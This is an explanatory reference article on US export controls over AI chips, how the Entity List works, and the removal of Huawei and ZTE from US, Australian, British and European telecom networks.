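# Chip bans, the US Entity List and restrictions on cloud and telecom infrastructure

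## The chips, data centres and networks in dispute

Since 2019 the United States and several of its allies have restricted what Chinese technology companies can buy, build, rent and connect to networks. The dispute concerns the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), the data centres that house them, and telecommunications networks. The US government has blacklisted companies such as Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips. It has required sellers to get permission before sending AI chips above set performance limits to China, and it has shut Chinese suppliers out of American telecom networks. Since November 2026 it has also restricted Chinese companies from renting chips located in data centres abroad. Allied governments have copied some of these measures and resisted others.

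### Training a model and running it

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. A language model turns text into grids of numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by other grids containing the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

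Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions of each next word are from the real text, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. This is too much work for a single processor. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 on an iPhone 12 would take more than 60,000 years. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4 on a reported 25,000 chips of a later, faster generation.

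Answering a question with a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing than training the model, but the work continues for as long as people use it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the active weights from memory again. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that with few users at once, a chip performs one or two operations for each byte it loads, though its design allows for two or three hundred. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory. Providers reduce the waiting by answering many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them, but a popular service still needs a very large number of chips. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*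 (2026) estimates that roughly half of the company's computing power in 2025 went to serving them and half to research and training. A developer that is short of chips can use more of them for one purpose only by using fewer for the other.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates recur throughout this subject, calculates the figure as follows:

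H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. US rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Both measures come from specification sheets, and neither includes memory speed. Two fleets with the same total can therefore perform quite differently at inference, where memory often limits the chip.

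### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, does not make its own chips. It designs them, a job that takes a year or longer, and sends the design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia's chips supply over 66 per cent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. (Higher figures for Nvidia are common. IAPS gives 80 to 95 per cent, but of a market that excludes the chips Google designs and rents out from its own data centres.)

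The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its machines coat a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The cycle repeats layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. Designers fit each chip to one manufacturing process, using technical data from the foundry, so Nvidia could not simply send the same files to another foundry if TSMC stopped work. China's largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes AI chips for Huawei.

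SMIC's main handicap is its lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are required for the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to draw its smallest features with an older generation of equipment.

A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. Packaging once did little more than protect the chip, but it now strongly affects how fast the finished chip runs.

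Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

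| Stage | Who holds it | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu argues that such a position seldom gets its power from the price the holder can charge. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds only about 1 per cent to that cost, but without the input the product cannot be made. His clearest example is gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible share of a chip's cost. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and it put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The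 argument applies less well to HBM, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip, so a rise in its price raises the chip's cost noticeably. The index also counts today's sellers but does not measure how many years a newcomer would need to join them, which is what matters most for a ban meant to hold back a rival.

### Owning chips and renting them

Data centres are the last stage of the supply chain, and their chips are often owned by one company and used by another. One reason is cost. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates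 that those four companies and Meta held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A cloud provider buys the chips, powers and cools them, and sells time on them. The customer chooses a region (a group of linked data centres near a named city), uploads its code and data, runs the job and downloads the result. A company in Shanghai could rent Nvidia chips that a Singaporean firm keeps in Malaysia and train a model on them without any chips entering China. Rules written for the shipment of goods do not cover that arrangement, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access. Renting exposes the customer in a way that buying does not, because the provider knows who holds the account and how much computing it uses, and can end the service the same day.

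The government of the country where a data centre stands also has some control over it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can impose rules on machines inside its borders much more easily than on machines abroad, where other states may contest its orders. In October 2023 they surveyed the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers and found regions with AI-capable graphics chips in only 30 countries. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, but none of China's offered the H100, while eight American regions and one Dutch region did. These counts don't show how many chips each region contains. Epoch AI estimates from later customs data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China made itself.

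### The parts of a telecom network

The dispute over telecom equipment is older than the one over AI chips, and it concerns sales in the opposite direction. The US government fears what China might do with Chinese equipment that American and allied operators have bought.

A mobile phone communicates by radio with a base station, the antennas and electronics on a mast or rooftop. Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE make this equipment, as do Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung. In 4G and 5G networks, the phone encrypts the traffic it sends by radio and the base station decrypts it, so whoever controls the base station can inspect what passes through. They can also switch off service in that area. Most apps add encryption between the phone and the company's server, so an eavesdropper at the base station would learn which addresses a phone contacts and how much data it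 sends, but not the words of a message.

The base stations connect to the core, the computers that run the network as a whole. The core checks that subscribers are genuine, tracks which base station each phone is using, directs calls and data, and carries out court-ordered wiretaps. An intruder there could follow one person across the country, read ordinary text messages or shut down the entire network. Because an intruder in the core could affect more of the network than one in a base station, some governments at first kept Huawei out of the core but let it supply radio equipment.

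Traffic between continents travels almost entirely through cables on the seabed. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, cite a 2013 estimate that about 300 cables carried 97 per cent of it. In 2008, a ship's anchor cut two cables near Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. A state can refuse to let a cable come ashore on its territory, or order the operator of one that does to copy the traffic.

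The operator has direct control at each of these points. The equipment supplier may also have access through software updates and remote maintenance. A government may be able to compel either of them, and the case against Huawei rests on this possibility.

### Central positions and what states do with them

Farrell and Newman, two political scientists, offer the most influential account of why such positions matter. They argue that global networks become concentrated as they grow, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, until a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Businesses build the hubs to save money, but the governments with authority over the hubs gain two powers that nobody planned. The first is the power to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could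 observe every inmate. The second is the power to cut off an opponent, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between about 11,000 financial institutions. As a book review in Lawfare recounts, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist groups' funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 it joined Europe in forcing SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

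In this theory, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could use its place at the centre of the internet to gather information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. Where several states share the hubs, they have to act together. This matters greatly for the chip bans because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. Washington therefore needs either the consent of those governments or some legal hold over the companies.

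Farrell and Newman examined two cases in detail, neither of them chips, and the older view they set out to rebut still has force for chips. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that dependence is usually mutual and that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps. Gallium is a fair example of mutual dependence, and Farrell and Newman allow that networks may change in the longer term. For chips, the disagreement is largely about how many years China needs to build its own lithography machines and memory plants, and how much the shortage harms it in the meantime.

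### Export controls and licences

An export control is a law that requires the government's permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. That permission, called a licence, covers particular goods going to a particular recipient, and the government can refuse it or attach conditions. American export controls apply mainly to what the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses* describes as dual-use items, which have both commercial and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can run a shopping assistant or help design a weapon.

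According to BIS, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. The exporter has to determine this before shipping. Most everyday goods need no licence, but even a simple item may need one if the buyer or use is of concern. The Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations, restricts sales based on who the buyer is. American controls also continue to apply after goods leave the country. A firm in Malaysia that resells a controlled Nvidia chip to China is making a "re-export" under the regulations and needs permission, as the first seller did. Telecom bans rest on different laws, which govern what domestic operators may buy and connect.

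The measures came in over fourteen years. In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives advised American companies to avoid equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, and lifted the ban that July after a settlement. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and that December the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List. Washington imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written on remote access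 to chips in third countries. It took effect four days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

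## How the US Entity List works

BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 to keep American goods away from foreign organisations that might be helping to spread nuclear weapons. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed firm even an ordinary office computer. By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, which sells sanctions-screening data. About 715 of the names on the list in July 2024 were Chinese, according to the online encyclopedia article *Entity List*. BIS has since added more, including 23 Chinese companies in a single round in September 2025.

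### From proposal to listing

The legal basis for the Entity List is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1754 authorises the government to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security or foreign policy, and to restrict exports of any controlled item to them. Section 1762 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments, as BIS notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A company can therefore first learn of its listing from the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

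To list an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This requires far less evidence than a prosecutor would need, and no court has to review it first. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing to include conduct that doesn't involve American goods. A Chinese company could therefore be listed for selling its own products to a foreign army that Washington opposes.

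The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, and any of them can propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee has 30 days to vote unless all its members agree to wait, and it can add a name by majority vote. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

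The vote has no effect on exporters until BIS publishes the listing, which can take a long time. Reuters (2026) reported in June that the committee had voted in 2025 to list DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. Neither had yet appeared on the list.

Each entry lists a licence requirement and a policy for reviewing licence applications. The requirement may cover particular goods or everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rulebook. It applies whenever the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so exporters cannot avoid it by sending the goods to a middleman. Exporters mostly cannot use the exceptions that otherwise let them ship many goods without a licence. BIS can also list an address without a company name, for instance when several listed firms share it, and the restrictions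 then apply to everyone who uses that address.

The review policy determines how BIS assesses a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers the application without that presumption.

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it or change its entry. BIS estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours. The departments then vote on the same timetable as for an addition, but removal has to be unanimous, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The company cannot appeal the decision within BIS. The committee also reviews the whole list every year.

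### What a listing does not do

A listing restricts what a company can receive. It does not freeze the company's money, and it does not stop Americans from buying its products or holding its shares. (Separate rules keep Huawei's equipment out of American telecom networks.)

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is much harsher than the Entity List. Americans may not deal with anyone on it unless the Treasury permits the transaction, and they must block and report any of that person's property they hold. A bank, for example, has to freeze a listed person's deposit, but it can keep an account for a company that appears only on the Entity List.

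The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of law that created it, limits whom the Pentagon may do business with. Unlike the Entity List, it imposes no export licence requirement. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The list had 134 names in 2025, and the June update added a net 54, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Pentagon now publishes a short explanation for each name, usually a tie to the Chinese state or a contribution to its defence industry. The listing does not stop an American supplier from selling to Alibaba, although the chip rules limit which chips it can sell.

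### Huawei and the chips from Taiwan

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on 16 May 2019. The reasons it published in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) came from a criminal indictment in New York. Prosecutors charged Huawei with supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence, and with deceiving the officials who enforce the Iran sanctions. BIS gave no other example of misconduct, although the public debate over Huawei was mostly about spying through telecom networks. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, described a broader purpose in a Commerce Department (2019) statement, saying the listing would stop foreign-owned firms from using American technology in ways that might undermine US security.

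BIS listed the 68 affiliates because Huawei could otherwise have placed its orders through them. It did not have to show that each one had done anything wrong. For all 69 companies, it required a licence for every item subject to the regulations, with a presumption of denial.

Days later BIS softened the effect with a temporary general licence, which any company that met the conditions could use without applying. The licence let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones working and exchange information about security flaws. BIS intended it to last only while customers found other suppliers, but extended it until August 2020, partly because of American carriers. A trade association had told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural carriers in the United States had Huawei equipment. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended the temporary licence and made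 only the permission for cybersecurity work permanent. It also listed 38 more affiliates, most of them cloud-computing units, which brought the total to 152.

Huawei's 2019 listing had left a much larger gap. It covered only American goods, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and a narrow class of foreign goods made directly with sensitive American technology. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, could still send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan and receive the finished chips.

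In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to close this gap. *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes BIS as aiming to "narrowly and strategically target Huawei's acquisition of semiconductors". The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2020), covered chips made to a Huawei design in a plant that relied on American technology. Foundries could finish chips already in production if they shipped them before 14 September 2020. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, even if they were made in the same plant, until BIS removed the design condition in August.

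Since then, a chip made in Taiwan has come under US law in the following way:

1. Huawei orders a processor from a Taiwanese foundry. The processor contains no American parts.
2. The foundry makes it with at least one essential machine that is itself a product of American technology or software of the kinds specified in the rule. The machine may have been built outside the United States. BIS counts equipment used at any stage of production as essential, including equipment that only tests the chips.
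3. The foundry knows that the processor will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the sale. Deliberately avoiding the facts does not protect it, because the regulations treat that as knowledge.
4. The processor is now subject to the US regulations, although it has never been in the United States, and the foundry needs a BIS licence to ship it. BIS presumes denial, but decides case by case if the chip can support only 4G or older telecom equipment.

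Practically every advanced foundry uses such machines. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when the grace period ended. TSMC depends on American toolmakers for spare parts and new equipment, so defying BIS would have put its plants at risk. This gave Washington the kind of legal hold over a foreign company that Farrell and Newman's theory requires, without needing a Taiwanese law.

The industry asked BIS to exempt older kinds of chip, such as simple radio components, that had been on the market for a decade. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. The rule applies only to companies whose entries carry a particular footnote, which BIS wrote for Huawei. BIS has since used a separate footnote for military buyers linked to Russia and Belarus. A listing without any such footnote restricts far fewer foreign-made goods.

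### Unlisted subsidiaries

BIS named Huawei's affiliates one by one because a listing did not automatically extend to them. Under the "legally distinct" standard, a listing covers a company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore set up a new subsidiary and order through it until BIS noticed. The seller would still break the law if it knew the goods were going on to the listed parent, but it might not know.

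BIS replaced this standard on 29 September 2025. Under the Affiliates Rule, set out in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 per cent falls under the same restrictions as its owners. BIS gives an example. Company A and Company B are both on the list. A owns 35 per cent of Company C, and B owns 15 per cent:

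35% + 15% = 50%

C is therefore restricted, though neither owner controls it alone. If the owners' entries differ, the stricter terms apply. A's entry has a presumption of denial and B's has case-by-case review, so C faces a presumption of denial. The result would be the same if A held 15 per cent and B held 35 per cent.

Company D, half owned by C, is restricted too, because the rule applies at each level where restricted companies own half or more. The percentages are not multiplied down the chain, so D is covered even though A and B's combined indirect stake in it is only 25 per cent (half of 50). If B had owned 14 per cent of C, the total would have been 49 per cent, and neither C nor D would have been covered automatically. A seller would still have had to treat the large minority holding as a warning sign and investigate.

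BIS took the 50 per cent threshold from the Treasury, partly because exporters already check ownership against the Treasury's list. Finding out who owns a customer still takes considerable work, and an exporter can be liable for an illegal sale even if it made an honest mistake. If it cannot establish what percentage a listed owner holds, it must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or find an exception. BIS predicted only 170 extra licence applications a year from the main change, but that figure excludes sales that exporters would abandon because the ownership was too hard to trace.

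The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. In return, China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and China extended a suspension of its own export restrictions on 16 American entities, as reported in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Arnold & Porter (2025) explain that the old standard applies until the suspension ends, so the restrictions do not cover separate subsidiaries that BIS has not listed.

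BIS had declared the old standard inadequate to protect national security, but then went back to it in exchange for minerals.

### How many licences BIS grants

A presumption of denial sounds close to a ban, but BIS has approved most applications to supply listed Chinese companies. Its figures for 2018 to 2023, which Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024), cover 3,934 applications:

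| Outcome | Applications | Share of applications | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | 67% | $335 billion | $127 million |
| Denied, revoked or returned without action | 1,293 | 33% | $545 billion | $421 million |

BIS approved only 38 per cent of licence applications by value. The applications it rejected were on average more than three times as large as those it approved. The totals combine companies under a presumption of denial with companies under case-by-case review. A licence also permits sales up to a certain value, but those sales may not have taken place. For comparison, BIS approved 85 per cent of export applications to all destinations in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

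Approvals have since fallen sharply. In its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, BIS said it had granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under President Biden, most of them for Huawei and SMIC. Between April and December 2025 it granted 16, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. BIS did not report how many applications it received in that period, so the approval rate cannot be compared with the earlier 67 per cent.

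Critics of the Biden-era licences argued that they undermined the listings, because a blacklisted company could keep buying billions of dollars of American goods. BIS under President Trump agrees, and calls the earlier practice "rubber-stamping". The case for granting licences is that older or widely available products do little for a Chinese company's most advanced work, and that refusing a licence hands the sale to a foreign competitor. The 4G exception for Huawei followed this reasoning. The total value of the licences cannot settle the argument, because it does not distinguish ordinary phone parts from chipmaking tools.

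### Secrecy, politics and delay

Critics often complain about this lack of detail. Licence decisions are confidential, and a company facing a listing has no right to see the evidence or answer it beforehand. Defenders reply that a company with advance warning would stockpile, and that publishing the evidence could expose intelligence sources. Congress addressed part of the problem in August 2025 with the Export Control Transparency Act, which requires BIS to report to Congress each year on every application to supply listed companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The report must include each application's applicant, recipient, goods, value and decision. The act doesn't help a listed company find out why BIS listed it.

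Others object that trade diplomacy decides who is listed. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It added 142 in 2025, but none between 9 October 2025 and the date of her letter. Reuters found more than 100 companies whose listings were waiting to be published. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that such a pause weakens existing listings, because buyers keep moving their orders to new intermediaries.

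BIS points to its 142 additions in 2025 and to much larger penalties for violations, but all those additions came before the pause. A better reply is that the 2018 act allows listings for foreign policy reasons, so using them in negotiations is lawful. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the trade truce caused the pause. Since Warren wrote, BIS has made at least one addition, listing the Singapore-based company Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Fox Business, 2026).

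Exporters' main complaint, which covers all export licences, is delay. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, only 30 per cent of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines. Some reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. BIS says it took 62 days on average in 2025, about the same as in 2024 and well within the 90 days the law allows. The average in 2023 was 38 days. Both accounts can be true, because the 2025 average covers only the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS finished processing that year and leaves out those still pending.

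## How Huawei and ZTE were excluded from telecom networks

Telecom bans limit who can buy from Huawei, and they began with a different concern than the Entity List, which limits what Huawei can buy. In the 2000s, operators around the world chose Huawei and ZTE mainly for their low prices and decent equipment, and most Western governments left the choice to the operators.

### The 2012 report and the ZTE denial order

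Huawei asked for the investigation that changed this in the United States. In February 2011 it published an open letter denying that its equipment was a security risk and inviting the US government to examine its operations, as the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012) recounts. Committee staff interviewed Huawei and ZTE officials at the companies' headquarters in China, and several members met senior executives in Hong Kong. Both companies testified at an open hearing in September 2012. This was the first time Chinese executives had testified before Congress, according to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*.

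The committee's two leaders, Rogers and Ruppersberger, concluded that China had the "means, opportunity, and motive" to misuse telecom companies. They based their case on what Beijing could order the companies to do, and on the companies' failure to give full answers about their ties to the Chinese state. The case did not depend on finding a hidden flaw in a Huawei product, and the public version of the report documented none. Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims* reported Huawei's reply that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence". The complaint was fair if the question was whether Huawei had spied, but the committee was asking whether Huawei could be trusted in future. No supplier can prove that it would refuse an order it has not yet received, and this difficulty applies to every later ban as well.

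The committee recommended that regulators block American mergers and acquisitions by the two companies, that government computer systems exclude their components, and that private firms buy from other suppliers (Pennington, 2012, *US panel*). The advice did not bind private carriers. The largest ones avoided Huawei, but many small rural carriers kept buying from it.

ZTE's worst crisis came from sanctions violations. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because it bars the company from any trade in goods subject to US export rules and bars others from supplying it with those goods, with almost no prospect of a licence.

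ZTE had told officials it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the violations, but later admitted it had not. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE's phones used Qualcomm processors and Google software, and its network equipment also contained American chips. On 9 May the company announced that its main business operations had stopped.

President Trump then said he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Under the new settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the order in July. Many members of Congress thought the President had traded away a security measure. That August, Congress used the annual defence act to ban federal purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment and to stop agencies from contracting with firms that relied on it.

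### Australia and Britain

Australia was the first country to exclude both companies from 5G altogether. On 23 August 2018 its government told carriers that they might be unable to protect their networks if they used a supplier likely to take orders from a foreign government, in conflict with Australian law. The guidance named no company, but Huawei announced the same day that it and ZTE could not supply 5G equipment.

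Australian officials had technical reasons for rejecting the compromise of barring Huawei only from the core. Older networks keep sensitive functions in a few central buildings. A 5G operator can move some of these functions closer to users to shorten delays, so equipment at the edge of the network may do work once done in the core. Australia's electronic intelligence agency concluded that a threat anywhere in a 5G network would threaten all of it.

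Britain, whose engineers had been inspecting Huawei's code since 2010, at first allowed the company a limited role. In January 2020 it barred high-risk vendors from the core of the 5G network and from sensitive sites such as military bases, and capped their share of the rest at 35 per cent. It allowed them this share because it worried about having too few suppliers. Without Huawei, British operators would in practice have depended on Ericsson and Nokia, and a serious fault at either could have affected much of the country.

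Britain's January 2020 policy on Huawei lasted less than six months. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule in May, Huawei lost access to the foundries that made its chips. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar parts, and that the centre could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Huawei's ties to Beijing had not changed since January, but this assessment led the government to impose a ban in July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. Ministers estimated that the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

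### The European Union and Germany

The EU had no comparable power to impose a ban, because its member states are responsible for national security. In January 2020 they agreed on a "toolbox" of voluntary measures for 5G. According to EUbusiness, governments promised to assess suppliers' risk profiles, restrict those they considered high-risk, exclude them where necessary from critical parts of the network such as the core, and encourage the use of several vendors.

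Three years later almost all member states had passed the necessary laws, but only ten had used them against a supplier. The European Commission (2023) called this "too slow". On the same day, it judged in its *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023) that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers". Still only 13 countries had acted by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

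Cost was one reason for the delay, especially in Germany, where about 60 per cent of 5G sites had Huawei equipment in late 2024. Fear of Chinese retaliation was another. According to The Next Web, Sweden banned both companies in October 2020, and the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson's revenue in China fell by 46 per cent the following year.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make removal compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as Eunews (2026) reported. The original proposal would have worked as follows:

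1. The Commission designates a country outside the EU as a cybersecurity concern.
2. It lists suppliers as high-risk because of their relationship with that country, and identifies the key parts of networks that need protection.
3. Mobile operators remove the listed suppliers' components from those parts within 36 months of the list's publication.
4. An operator that breaks the supply-chain rules faces a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, depending on the breach, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

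The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that removal would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10.2 billion to €12.9 billion in total. The Commission expects long-term benefits to offset most of the initial expense. It quantifies the savings from simpler compliance rules, up to €14.6 billion for businesses, but not the attacks or outages the law would prevent. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, approvingly reports a warning from the chief executives of 17 European operators that compulsory removal would divert money from building 5G and 6G.

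Many governments also want to decide for themselves whether to exclude a supplier. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) records that several asked the Council's lawyers to examine the proposal's legal basis. The Commission relies on its power to harmonise the single market, but excluding a supplier because a foreign government might influence it looks much more like a national security decision, which the treaties leave to member states.

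The governments have since weakened the proposal in two ways. In September they suggested a more flexible deadline that would depend on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In late November they dropped the plan to designate countries, reportedly for fear of Chinese retaliation. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that the EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Huawei's equipment could therefore still be banned, but the Commission would probably have to make a separate case against each supplier.

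Parliament and the governments still have to agree on the final text. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) considered adoption more likely in 2027 than in 2026. If the Commission published its list in 2027 and the final text kept the 36-month period, operators would have until 2030 to comply.

In July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica agreed with Germany's interior ministry to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace critical functions in the systems that manage the rest of the network. The agreement largely exempts base stations, where most of the equipment is.

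The German network regulator now plans to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, which would let the interior ministry ban particular manufacturers there too. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), the regulator argues that base stations perform central security functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. All the network operators call the classification disproportionate. As of early November, the regulator had not said when it would finish its catalogue of critical functions, and no official cost estimate existed. Deutsche Telekom is also urging Berlin to resist the EU law (Seyfferth, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, 2026).

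### The Covered List and the bill for replacement

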